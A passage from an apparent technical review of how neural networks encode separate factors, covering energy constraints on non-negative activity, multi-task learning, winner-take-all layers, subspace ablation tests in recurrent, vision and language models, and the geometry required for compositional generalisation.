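The sharing increased with the number of contexts. In networks trained on three, four and five contexts, each context-dependent pathway was active in all contexts but one. A second hidden layer allows more switching patterns, including some that depend on both object and context, but all first-layer units were still active for every input, and the second-layer pathways were again active in two of the three contexts. The match was looser with two hidden layers because the timing of learning varied between runs.

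These networks had no penalty on their activity or weights, so the only pressure was to reduce the error.

### Training on many tasks

Training a network on several tasks that depend on the same factors can separate those factors without making each neuron respond to only one. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) used a fixed network to scramble five normally distributed factors into an input of roughly 190 dimensions. A second network then learned several yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task divided the space of factor values in two with a random flat boundary, so the answers generally depended on several factors.

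Linear classifiers and regressions were trained on the layer just before the outputs, using one half of the factor space, and tested on the other half, much as in cross-condition generalisation. When the network had been trained on a single task, this layer kept little more than the answer to that task. With eight tasks, the classifiers exceeded 90% accuracy in the other half, and with nine tasks the regressions exceeded an $R^2$ of 0.8.

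Whether a network recovers the factors depends on what its tasks have in common. The output layer computes weighted sums, so the layer before it needs enough dimensions to produce all the answers. Ten tasks with flat boundaries in a five-factor space have ten sets of answers that vary mostly along the same five dimensions, and training strengthens those dimensions. Johnston and Fusi also used tasks that divided the factor space into a grid and assigned a random answer to each cell. These tasks have little in common, and networks trained only on them did not recover the factors. But networks that learned 15 tasks with flat boundaries kept a strongly factor-like geometry even when also trained on more than 45 grid tasks.

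Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove a related result for networks that receive noisy observations over time and estimate the probability of each answer. Let $\mu$ be the best estimate of the factors after $t$ observations with noise $\sigma$. Suppose the boundary for task $i$ is perpendicular to the unit vector $c_i$ and has offset $b_i$. The correct probability of "yes" is then

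$$\hat Y_i = \Phi\left(\frac{c_i^\top \mu - b_i}{\sigma/\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the distance of $\mu$ from the boundary. If $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$ is 0.1, a probability of 84% means that $\mu$ lies 0.1 from the boundary on the "yes" side. Distances from enough boundaries fix the position of $\mu$, so a network that gives all the correct probabilities must contain the factor estimates. Without noise, every probability would be 0 or 1, and the distances would be lost.

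The theorem requires optimal probability estimates, some noise, and at least as many tasks as factors. The task boundaries must together constrain every factor. If the output function is sigmoid-like, a linear probe can recover the factors approximately. The directions for the factors also become perpendicular when there are many more random tasks than factors.

In experiments by Vafidis and colleagues, recurrent networks with 64 ReLU units learned tasks that depended on two factors. A linear regression trained on three quadrants of the factor space had a median $R^2$ of 0.96 in the remaining quadrant, compared with 0.97 when trained on all four. The angle between the factor directions approached 90 degrees as the number of tasks grew. In GPT-2 transformers, the directions were close to perpendicular once there were as many tasks as factors. Yet both kinds of network had units that responded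 to both factors. The researchers warn that metrics based on one factor per neuron may fail to detect this kind of disentanglement.

These explanations give no reason for factors to align with single neurons, because the output weights can rotate together with the layer they read. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, reach the same conclusion by working out which code is optimal. They derive a formula for the average error of a simple linear readout on new tasks that share the same factors. The error depends on four statistics of the whole population, including how much the directions for different factors overlap. The code with the lowest error puts independent factors along perpendicular directions, which need not align with single neurons.

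### Non-negative activity at minimum energy

Whittington and colleagues prove that each neuron will encode a single factor if activity cannot be negative, as with firing rates or ReLU outputs, and the network minimizes energy use, measured as the average sum of squared activities.

Two independent factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, spread uniformly between −1 and 1, show why. Each has a variance of 1/3. Every neuron needs a baseline that raises its lowest activity to zero. In an aligned code,

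$$r_1 = z_1 + 1, \qquad r_2 = z_2 + 1$$

The energy of a neuron is its variance plus its squared baseline, which is $\tfrac13 + 1$ here, or 2.67 for both neurons. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the code is

$$r_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt2} + \sqrt2, \qquad r_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2} + \sqrt2$$

The variances are the same, but the baselines must be larger because both factors can lower a neuron's activity at the same time. The energy rises to $2(\tfrac13 + 2) = 4.67$, although the code contains the same information.

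The general proof uses the same comparison. If the factors range from $-a$ to $a$ and a neuron gives them weights $m_1$ and $m_2$, its squared baseline is

$$a^2\left(|m_1| + |m_2|\right)^2 = a^2\left(m_1^2 + m_2^2 + 2|m_1||m_2|\right)$$

Whittington and colleagues hold the total variance of the layer constant, because otherwise the code with the lowest energy would be no activity at all. This fixes the sum of the squared weights over all neurons, so only the term $2|m_1||m_2|$ can still decrease. That term is zero only if at least one of the two weights is zero, so the energy is lowest when every neuron has at least one zero weight.

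A second theorem covers networks that receive a linear mixture of the factors instead of the factors themselves. Pure neurons still minimise the energy if the layer reconstructs the input exactly, the readout weights are limited in size, and the mixture gives the factors perpendicular directions of equal length. In simulations with six factors, linear networks developed pure neurons when all the constraints were present, but their neurons mixed factors when any one constraint was removed. Penalties that only encouraged sparse activity did not produce pure neurons.

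Both theorems are about linear codes, but nonlinear networks partly followed the same pattern. When Whittington and colleagues cubed the inputs to a deep ReLU network, neurons in the early layers, which had to undo the cubing, mixed factors, while neurons in the later layers each encoded a single factor. Adding a ReLU to the compressed layer of a β-VAE, whose training penalty already limits activity, raised the model's MIG.

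The lack of an energy constraint may explain why other ReLU networks end up mixed. The units in Jarvis and colleagues' networks were also non-negative, but training did not penalize large baselines. Non-negativity also does not determine which neuron encodes which factor, because swapping two neurons changes neither the information nor the energy. In brains, according to *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026), genetically distinct cell types partly constrain this assignment.

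### Which combinations of factors occur

Whittington and colleagues assume independent factors. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) replace this assumption with an exact condition for when linear autoencoders that minimise activity and weight energy keep factors in separate neurons. The condition depends mainly on whether extreme values of the factors occur together.

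Suppose that two factors have mean zero, are uncorrelated and range from −1 to 1. Two pure neurons need baselines of 1 each. If a mixed neuron that responds to $z_1 + z_2$ needs a baseline of $b$, mixing saves energy when

$$b^2 < 1^2 + 1^2$$

If both factors can be −1 at once, $b$ is 2, so $b^2$ is 4 and mixing the factors is less efficient than keeping them apart. If that combination never occurs in the data and the sum of the factors never falls below −1.2, $b^2$ is only 1.44 and mixing is more efficient.

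The full condition also depends on the correlations between factors. Together with the lowest value of each factor, these correlations define an ellipse in the space of factor values. Neurons become pure if and only if the smallest convex shape around all the data points contains this ellipse. For two uncorrelated factors with a minimum of −1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside data that fill a square from −1 to 1 in both directions. Correlated factors can also produce pure neurons if the data include all the corners of their range.

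In the example of shape and colour, leaving out blue circles is enough to make mixing optimal. A neuron that responds as $s + c$ then has an activity of 2 for red squares and 0 for red circles and blue squares, so it needs no baseline. Blue circles would lower its activity to −2, and it would need one. Researchers who withhold an extreme combination from training to test compositional generalisation may therefore encourage mixing.

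Dorrell and colleagues tested the prediction in a nonlinear network. The network saw images with one bright pixel and had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and where in that region it was. With ReLU units and penalties on activity and weights, different neurons encoded the two factors when the factors were independent. Removing the corner combinations caused strong mixing. Removing the diagonal, or making the factors correlated while keeping the corners, caused much less. An autoencoder and a network trained on realistic images gave similar results.

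The condition also fits recordings from grid cells, neurons in rodents that fire at regularly spaced locations. In one experiment the possible reward sites were fixed for the day, and the cells' firing patterns shifted towards the rewards. In another, the animals also searched for randomly placed rewards, and the cells kept their purely spatial code. Dorrell and colleagues modelled this by training linear recurrent networks to report their own position and their displacement from a reward. Neurons became mixed only when every training room had fixed reward sites. Having random rewards in some rooms was enough to keep them pure, even though position and reward were still correlated.

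Mixing can also be an artefact of the analysis. Another of their networks tracked three objects, and each neuron encoded one object. When the analysis left out one object, the neurons that encoded it appeared to mix the other two, because the objects' positions were correlated.

A weakness of the theory is that it requires perfect reconstruction, so a single very rare combination of factors can decide whether neurons mix them. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed small reconstruction errors, the optimal code ignored very improbable points. In practice, the relevant range is therefore the one that affects the network's error, which is harder to determine.

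### Winner-take-all layers

A stricter nonlinearity can force alignment without an energy penalty. In a winner-take-all layer, units are divided into groups called heads. In each head, the unit with the largest input outputs 1 and the others output 0. In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026) studied networks with such a layer just before the outputs. The networks had to solve many tasks that depended on categorical factors, such as shape and colour.

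Their theorem states that each head encodes exactly one factor, with one unit for each category, if:

- the input preserves all the information about the factors, however scrambled it is;
- the network predicts the correct probabilities for every combination of factor values;
- each probability comes from a weighted sum of category indicators passed through a sigmoid, and the tasks together constrain every category (the task matrix has full rank);
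- there is one head per factor, with as many units as the factor has categories. The proof covers factors with equal numbers of categories.

Under these conditions, the factors must be linearly readable from the layer, and its outputs can only be 0 or 1. A 45-degree rotation is impossible because it would need intermediate values. It is also impossible for one head to encode shape while the other encodes the XOR of shape and colour, which separates red squares and blue circles from the other objects. That code identifies every object, but no weighted sum of its units gives the colour. Only the order of the heads, and of the units within each head, remains arbitrary.

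The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a solution. Gutheil and colleagues ran each of these experiments five times:

| Experiment | Tasks | Runs with a fully aligned code |
|---|---|---|
| Five factors with five categories each, matching heads | 30 | 3 of 5 |
| Five factors with 3 to 9 categories, ten units per head | 50 | 4 of 5 |
| The same, with five irrelevant factors added | 50 | 5 of 5 |
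| Images of coloured shapes, ten units per head | 50 | 3 of 5 |

In the first two experiments, the successful runs were exactly those that solved the tasks perfectly. In the larger heads, several units could represent the same category, so the code was modular but not always compact. The image network also had a penalty favouring sparse readout weights, and preliminary runs without it gave weaker alignment. The two unsuccessful image runs still recovered 26 and 28 of the 29 categories.

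When softmax, a smooth version of winner-take-all, replaced the hard competition, several units stayed partly active and the network did not recover the factors. Gutheil and colleagues suggest that their theory might help explain why transformers, whose attention layers use softmax, generalise well, but their own softmax result weakens that suggestion.

### Conditions that favour mixing or alignment

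| Condition | Likely code | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Only weighted sums act on the layer | no preferred rotation | symmetry argument; Adam can break the symmetry |
| ReLU units, tasks that depend on context, no energy penalty | mixed neurons shared between contexts | theory and simulations for one family of tasks |
| Many tasks that depend on the same factors | separate directions, with no preference for pure neurons | theorem for the directions; mixed units in trained networks |
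| Non-negative activity, energy penalty, all extreme combinations present | one factor per neuron | proof for linear codes; simulations of nonlinear networks |
| The same constraints, but an important corner missing | mixed neurons | proof for linear codes; simulations of nonlinear networks |
| Hard winner-take-all heads and enough tasks | one factor per head | proof for perfect predictors; 15 of 20 runs |

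Some of these conditions can occur together. Training on many tasks separates the factors without fixing a rotation, and an energy penalty on non-negative units could then fix one. Whittington and colleagues note that a random linear mixture of a few factors into many outputs approximately meets the perpendicularity condition of their second theorem, and a large set of random tasks resembles such a mixture. Vafidis and colleagues drew their factors uniformly from a square, which has corners, so an energy penalty should push the mixed units in their ReLU networks towards representing single factors.

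The same penalty should have much less effect in Johnston and Fusi's main setting, where the factors are normally distributed with equal variances, because neurons then need about the same baselines whether they encode single factors or mixtures. Johnston and Fusi penalised activity in some of their networks, and the factors remained separate. However, their measures test whether decoders generalise, and would give the same result for pure and mixed neurons.

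## What do the two approaches find in the same trained networks?

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla ran a neuron-level test and two subspace tests on the same layers to find out whether a layer keeps two functions apart. A function can be a whole task, such as comparing two stimuli, or a property of the input, such as the style of an image.

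### Three ways to split a layer

Each test multiplies the layer's activity $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and cuts the result into three blocks:

$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

Block A should serve one function and block B the other. The residual block holds everything else, since a layer usually carries more information than two functions need. The tests differ in which matrices they allow:

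- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each neuron belongs to exactly one block.
- A rotation allows perpendicular subspaces in any orientation.
- An invertible linear map also allows oblique subspaces. An upper limit on its condition number keeps it from stretching some directions far more than others.

The rotated square of shape and colour fails the first test and passes the second. The skewed code, $r_1 = s + c$ and $r_2 = 0.1c$, passes only the third, using $z_A = r_1 - 10r_2 = s$ and $z_B = 10r_2 = c$. This map has a condition number of about 20, so a limit of 10 would exclude it.

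Every permutation is also a rotation by the definition used here, and every rotation is an invertible map with a condition number of 1. A more flexible family should therefore never do worse if the search for $Q$ works well, so the most informative result is the strictest family that succeeds.

The permutation test is more lenient than MIG because it allows a function to use any number of neurons, as long as the other function does not need them. Failing this test is therefore better evidence of mixing than a low MIG, which can also occur when a network has several copies of a pure neuron.

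### How training finds the blocks

For recurrent networks with explicit tasks, Saha and colleagues attached a linear readout to each block. They adjusted $Q$ and both readouts together to reduce the error on task A using block A and the error on task B using block B. This makes each block sufficient for its own task but does not penalise block A for also containing information about task B.

Pretrained image and language models have no such pair of tasks, so the researchers used pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in another. For the content block, a pair consisted of the same photograph in two artistic styles. For the style block, it consisted of two photographs in the same style. If $x_i^+$ is the partner of input $x_i$ and the $x_j^-$ are other inputs, the loss for block A is

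$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\left(\operatorname{sim}(z_A(x_i),\, z_A(x_i^+))/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\left(\operatorname{sim}(z_A(x_i),\, z_A(x_j^-))/\tau\right)}$$

where sim measures similarity and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to it. The loss is low when the block gives partners more similar activity than it gives other inputs. Since the partners in a content pair differ in style, the content block does best if it ignores style. Unlike the task readouts, this loss pushes directly towards separation.

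### Ablation and the double dissociation index

Neurologists argue that two functions depend on separate parts of the brain when damage to one part impairs only the first function and damage to another part impairs only the second. Saha and colleagues applied this test, called double dissociation, to blocks. At every time step, they transformed the recurrent network's activity with $Q$, set one block to zero, transformed the result back with $Q^{-1}$ and let the network continue. They measured its accuracy on both tasks.

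One set of ten networks had to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a context signal. With an invertible map, the average accuracies were:

| Block removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Residual | 0.724 | 0.720 |

Removing the motion block lowers motion accuracy by 0.364, the intended effect, and colour accuracy by 0.036, the collateral damage. For the colour block, the intended drop is 0.314 and the collateral drop is 0.026. The double dissociation index (DDI) combines the four numbers:

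$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\left(\min(\text{intended drops}) - \max(\text{collateral drops}),\ 0\right)$$

Here the formula gives $0.314 - 0.036 = 0.28$. Because it takes the smaller intended drop and the larger collateral drop, one strong effect cannot make up for a weak one.

The index can reach 1 in theory, but its practical maximum depends on the task. With two possible answers, a network that has lost all information about the stimulus still scores 0.5 by guessing. The largest intended drop to expect is therefore 0.37, so an index of 0.28 is about three quarters of the practical maximum.

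### Networks trained on many tasks

The main experiment used recurrent networks of 256 units trained on 11 tasks that tested abilities such as working memory, comparing stimuli and following context. The earlier study that introduced this family of tasks trained networks on 20 of them and found that the activation function largely determined whether units specialised. With ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, more than 80% of the networks formed more than five clusters of units, each serving a subset of the tasks. With tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1, or a rectified version of it, about 80% formed only two clusters, the minimum the analysis allowed.

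Those researchers did not rule out hidden structure. They noted that linearly mixing the units of a clustered network would make the clusters disappear at the level of single units. They suggested studying unclustered networks through the activity of the whole population.

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) argued that tanh networks contain similar clusters, but that these are not aligned with the neuron axes. They trained networks on 15 tasks and divided each task into periods, such as seeing a stimulus, remembering it and responding. For each period, they measured how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli. Two periods that use the same directions in activity space produce a similar pattern of variances across the units, even if every unit has mixed selectivity. The similarities between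 periods in tanh networks resembled those in networks with other activation functions, and trained networks resembled each other more than they resembled untrained ones.

This evidence is correlational. Driscoll and colleagues also silenced clusters of units, but the lesions they describe were in a softplus network, where silencing one cluster, for example, impaired only tasks with a delayed response. Much like Whittington and colleagues, they attribute the difference between activation functions to non-negative activity combined with an activity penalty. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* also found different activity patterns in tanh networks than in ReLU and sigmoid networks on two simpler tasks.

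Saha and colleagues tested the idea with ablation. They chose two tasks that have little in common. In one, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, it has to report the stronger of two stimuli. They first measured each unit's preference by comparing how much its activity varies during task A and task B:

$$\mathrm{FTV}_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_A(h_i) - \operatorname{Var}_B(h_i)}{\operatorname{Var}_A(h_i) + \operatorname{Var}_B(h_i)}$$

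This fractional task variance is 1 for a unit that varies only during task A and −1 for one that varies only during task B. In the softplus network, 74% of the units were beyond 0.5 in one direction or the other, compared with 30% in the tanh network. The researchers then computed the DDI for four kinds of split:

| Split | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
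| Best reordering of neurons found by training | at least 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, removing the neurons most specialised for one task impaired the other task so much that the index was zero, and searching for a better assignment of neurons hardly helped. Rotating the same activity produced a clear double dissociation. This confirms Driscoll and colleagues' suggestion for this pair of tasks, using an intervention instead of a correlation.

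Neuron-level analysis missed real structure in the tanh network, but even the most flexible split separated the two tasks less there than in the softplus network. A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so random responses would be 20% accurate, and the index can reach only roughly 0.8 in practice. The softplus network comes close to that maximum with a rotation, but the tanh network reaches only about half of it.

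Small differences in the table mean little. The invertible map scores slightly below the rotation in the softplus network, even though its training started from that rotation. This may be because the researchers chose the version saved during training that had the largest intended drops in accuracy, without accounting for collateral damage.

They also tested two pairs of tasks that share much of their computation. One pair consisted of comparing two stimuli and making the same comparison after a delay. The other consisted of the original comparison and a version in which a context cue determines which stimuli count. Across all the subspace sizes and condition number limits they tried, the best index for an invertible map was 0.05 in the softplus network and 0.002 in the tanh network. A valid test should give low values for such pairs, since no part of the network could be removed without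 affecting both tasks. However, the experiments cover only three of the 55 pairs that can be formed from the 11 tasks, so they do not establish how many pairs separate.

### Directions that decode but do not matter

In the networks that reported motion or colour, neither reordering neurons nor rotating the activity gave an index much above zero. Saha and colleagues tried six subspace sizes, from 2 to 50 dimensions, with the same result. The invertible map reached an index of 0.28 with 15 dimensions per block, and increasing the block size beyond 15 to 20 dimensions improved it little.

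They compared this with a common method that uses regression to find the single direction that best predicts each variable. The regressions explained 77% of the variance in motion and 76% in colour. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.03. But removing either direction from the activity at every time step changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

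The ablations show that these networks don't depend on the separate motion and colour axes that the probes and angles suggest, even though some rotation could place those axes on two neurons. Saha and colleagues conclude that the necessary computation is spread over more dimensions. BERT's redundant storage of gender caused a similar problem. Perpendicular decoding directions are therefore weak evidence that two computations are separate, unless removing the directions also changes what the network does.

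### Content and style in image networks

For image networks, Saha and colleagues measured what information each block contains. They rendered 100 photographs in 100 painting styles, so each of the 10,000 test images shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. For every image, they found the 99 nearest neighbours in each block. Style selectivity is the share of neighbours in the style block that have the same style as the image, divided by that share in the content block. Content selectivity is the share of neighbours in the content block that have the same content, divided by that share in the style block. For either measure, a value of 1 means that the blocks do not differ.

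The results for Swin-Base, a vision transformer, were:

| Split | Style selectivity | Content selectivity | Style advantage, nearest neighbour | Content advantage, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Invertible map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

Training found no assignment of neurons that separated content from style, but a rotation of the same activity separated them substantially. The last two columns, which give the relative advantage of the intended block using only the nearest neighbour, show that the separation is uneven. With the invertible map, the nearest neighbour in the content block shares the image's style only 14% as often as the nearest neighbour in the style block does. But the nearest neighbour in the style block shares the image's content 69% as often as the nearest neighbour in the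 content block does, so the style block still contains a good deal of information about content.

The invertible map also gave the best separation in other Swin models, ConvNeXt and VGG networks, and vision transformers. The exceptions were the ResNets, which are convolutional networks with connections that skip layers. Both of their selectivities stayed below 1.3 even with the invertible map.

Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets encode style in a way that is harder to separate linearly. The layer they tested is close to the output, so it may instead have discarded most information about style. Both blocks would then contain mainly content, and neither would have much of an advantage. Probing the whole layer for style would help decide between these explanations.

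Human brain data, which were not used to train the blocks, give some support for the split. When people looked at photographs, the style block better predicted activity in the early visual areas V1 and V2, while the content block better predicted activity in later areas involved in recognising objects.

### Syntax and semantics in language models

The language experiments followed the same plan. For training, Saha and colleagues used 3,900 sentences with paraphrases and had a language model write another sentence for each, with the same grammatical structure but different words. They tested the blocks on 627 other sentences, each with 70 paraphrases and 70 sentences of the same structure. The syntax score is the syntax block's relative advantage over the semantics block in finding a sentence with the same structure. The semantics score is the semantics block's relative advantage over the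 syntax block in finding a paraphrase. A score of 0 means no advantage.

These are the scores for the nearest neighbour:

| Model | Split | Syntax | Semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Permutation | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| | Rotation | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| | Invertible map | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | Permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| | Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| | Invertible map | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Permutation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
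| | Rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| | Invertible map | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The caption of the paper's main language table names Pythia 410M, but the text identifies the model as GPT-2 XL. The appendix lists the same numbers under Pythia 410M, so the caption is right. The mistake does not affect the general pattern, because reordering neurons does worst in all three models. But the text describes the invertible map as the best, and for Pythia 410M it is not consistently better than the rotation.

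GPT-2 XL gives the sharpest contrast between the two approaches. Choosing neurons gives no advantage at all, and a rotation gives a large one.

The labels "syntax" and "semantics" need some caution. The researchers point out that paraphrases often share words with the original sentence, so the semantics block may partly track vocabulary. The syntax result is more surprising, because sentences with the same structure shared few words.

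### Could a flexible map invent the separation?

More flexible maps usually gave better results, which raises the suspicion that a map with enough freedom could separate anything. Saha and colleagues ran several controls:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Random maps with the same amounts of stretching as the learned ones, in the motion and colour networks | DDI of 0.001, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps |
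| Maps retrained on shuffled motion and colour targets | DDI of 0.01 |
| Maps retrained on shuffled content and style labels in Swin-Base | selectivities between 1.00 and 1.03 |
| Separating an image's content from its category, using stylised handwritten digits | the category block had no advantage for category |

The random maps show that stretching activity space is not enough to produce a dissociation. The shuffled labels rule out overfitting, since a map that had memorised its training examples would not find matching neighbours among new images. The digit test is the most demanding because its labels are real. The content of an image determines which digit it shows, so a block that contains the content must also contain the category, and the method failed to separate them, as it should.

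Selectivity also stayed high for many block sizes, provided that neither block took up more than about 40% of the dimensions. Some maps in these tests had condition numbers of around 10,000. A map with that much stretching could separate two directions that are only a hundredth of a degree apart, so "bounded" can be a very weak restriction. Saha and colleagues note that the separation also occurred at much lower condition numbers.

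Even with these controls, success with an invertible map may show little more than successful linear probes do. If two properties add linearly and linear probes can decode both, the probes' weights can serve as rows of $Q$, and an invertible map will then separate the properties. Success with a rotation requires separate perpendicular subspaces, so in Swin-Base and the language models, the rotation results are stronger evidence for subspace structure than the invertible-map results, even though the rotation scores are mostly lower.

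Retrieval also doesn't show that the image and language models use the blocks separately. The motion and colour axes from the regressions also contained the right information, yet removing them had almost no effect. Saha and colleagues propose removing the content block from an image network and checking whether it can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures. Repeating the analysis on untrained networks would be another useful control, showing how much of the separation comes from training.

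Removing the residual block from the motion and colour networks lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 percentage points. These networks therefore combine two fairly separate subspaces with other activity that both tasks need, which also limits the claim that they are modular.

### Transformers trained on known factors

In pretrained models, nobody knows the true factors. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, avoided this problem by generating the training data themselves. At each step, five hidden random processes each produced a symbol, three of them choosing from three symbols and the other two from four. Each of the $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ possible combinations became a single token. Small transformers learned to predict the next token, with no indication that the tokens had parts.

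To predict well, a network must track what the tokens so far reveal about the hidden state of each process. Two numbers are enough for each process, so a code that tracks the five processes separately needs $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions. A code that tracks every combination of hidden states needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$. When the processes are independent, the smaller code loses no information, because the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities.

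After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance in the residual stream, whereas the code for all combinations would have needed 135. Linear regression recovered the state of all five processes. Results were similar with a residual stream of 480 dimensions, which had ample room for the larger code, so a lack of space does not explain why the smaller code emerged.

To find the subspace for one process, Shai and colleagues varied only that process's symbols and kept the other four sequences fixed as a background. They subtracted the mean activity for each background, combined the results from many backgrounds, and took the principal components. They then compared the subspaces in two ways.

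The first was to count dimensions. The five subspaces had 14 dimensions counted separately and 12 combined, so they shared few directions. A match between these counts would show only that the subspaces have no direction in common, although the paper treats it as a sign that they are perpendicular. For example, the two directions in the skewed code almost coincide, but together they still span two dimensions.

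The second comparison does test for perpendicular subspaces. It averages the squared cosines of the principal angles $\theta_i$ between two subspaces, where $d$ is the dimension of the smaller one:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one lies inside the other. For the skewed code, it is 0.99. During training, the overlap fell sharply for all ten pairs of processes, but only for the first two principal components of each process, and each process needs two dimensions.

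The separation was already present in the token embeddings, the vectors the network assigns to tokens before further processing. The embeddings had about 12 important dimensions, two for each process with three symbols and three for each process with four. The network had learned from sequence statistics alone which tokens shared a hidden symbol.

### When the factors are not independent

Shai and colleagues next linked the processes in a chain, so that each one's behaviour depended on symbols from those before it. An observer who saw the tokens could still track each process separately without losing information. The transformer again needed about 10 dimensions. The evidence comes from the number of dimensions and from regressions, because varying one process at a time does not work when the others react to it. The result suggests that a network can represent statistically dependent factors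 compactly, as long as the observed data allow each one to be tracked separately.

Random noise makes it inaccurate to track each process separately. In a third experiment, each token had a probability $\varepsilon$ of being replaced by a random one. An unlikely symbol from one process is then evidence that the whole token was replaced, which makes the symbols from the other four processes less reliable too. The best estimate for one process now depends on the others, and ten dimensions can no longer hold all the useful information.

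At every noise level up to 50%, the transformers still went through a stage with about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With 5% noise or less, they stayed close to this code. With more noise, they gradually added dimensions and made better predictions.

Shai and colleagues interpret the early stage as a built-in preference for separating factors. Separate tracking captures much of what is predictable, so a simpler possible explanation is that gradient descent learns it first because it reduces the error fastest, as with the shared units that Jarvis and colleagues studied. The experiment shows the order of learning but does not distinguish between these explanations.

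Recurrent networks showed the same tendency less clearly. A simple one with 32 units needed 10 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance, while one with 64 units needed about 16.

These experiments measured subspaces in the residual stream, where the architecture gives the neuron axes no special role, so they do not show whether single neurons matched single processes. They also used small networks and artificial data. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) examined variables that change independently within a text and found additive structure in pretrained models too, but the subspaces were not perpendicular and shared some information. This result is closer to what Saha and colleagues found in Swin-Base, where a rotation only partly separated content from style and an oblique map did better.

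## Does generalising to new combinations require single-factor neurons?

Generalising to new combinations does not require single-factor neurons, at least when the readouts are linear. Uselis and colleagues prove what geometry a layer must have for readouts trained on some combinations of factor values to work on all the others. Their conditions concern sums and right angles in activity space, and rotating the layer preserves both, even when it mixes several factors into each neuron.

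### The theorem

The theorem is about a fixed encoder that turns every combination of factor values into one point in activity space. Each factor has its own linear readout, which a researcher trains by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers. With $k$ binary factors there are $2^k$ combinations. The theorem covers two kinds of training set:

- any selection of $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, one more than half;
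- an anchor combination and the $k$ combinations that differ from it in exactly one factor.

With ten factors, these training sets contain 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations. An arbitrary half would not be enough, because it could contain only squares, and a network cannot learn shape from squares alone.

Uselis and colleagues define compositional generalisation by three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination, some region of activity space exists in which the readouts together report that combination.
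- Transferability: whichever permitted training set the researcher uses, the readouts classify all $2^k$ combinations correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, but divisibility is useful by itself for working out how many dimensions a layer needs.

If all three requirements hold, the point $z_c$ for a combination $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ must be a sum of one vector per factor value, and the shifts that different factors cause must be perpendicular:

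$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}, \qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})^\top(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}) = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

For shape and colour, this means that the four points form a rectangle.

### Why the training method leads to a rectangle

When a flat boundary can separate the training examples, gradient descent never settles on final weights, because longer weights always lower the loss further. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weights nevertheless converges. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the gradient, so the weights end up as a combination of these examples, which are called support vectors. The limit is the max-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from both classes. If the labels $y_n$ are $+1$ and $-1$, it solves

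$$\min_{w,b} \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_n\left(w^\top z_n + b\right) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example}$$

This boundary cuts the shortest segment between the two classes in half at a right angle. Each end of the segment can be a single point in a class or a weighted average of several.

The proof is easiest to follow with two factors, here shape and colour. Let $w^\top z + b$ be the score of a point, with squares having positive scores for shape and red objects having positive scores for colour.

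1. Train on the red square, the blue square and the red circle. The red circle is the only circle, so it must be a support vector, and its shape score is exactly −1.
2. Every combination is the only one of its kind in some training set, and stability makes the readouts the same for all training sets. Every square therefore has a shape score of +1 and every circle −1, whatever the colour. The same reasoning applies to colour.
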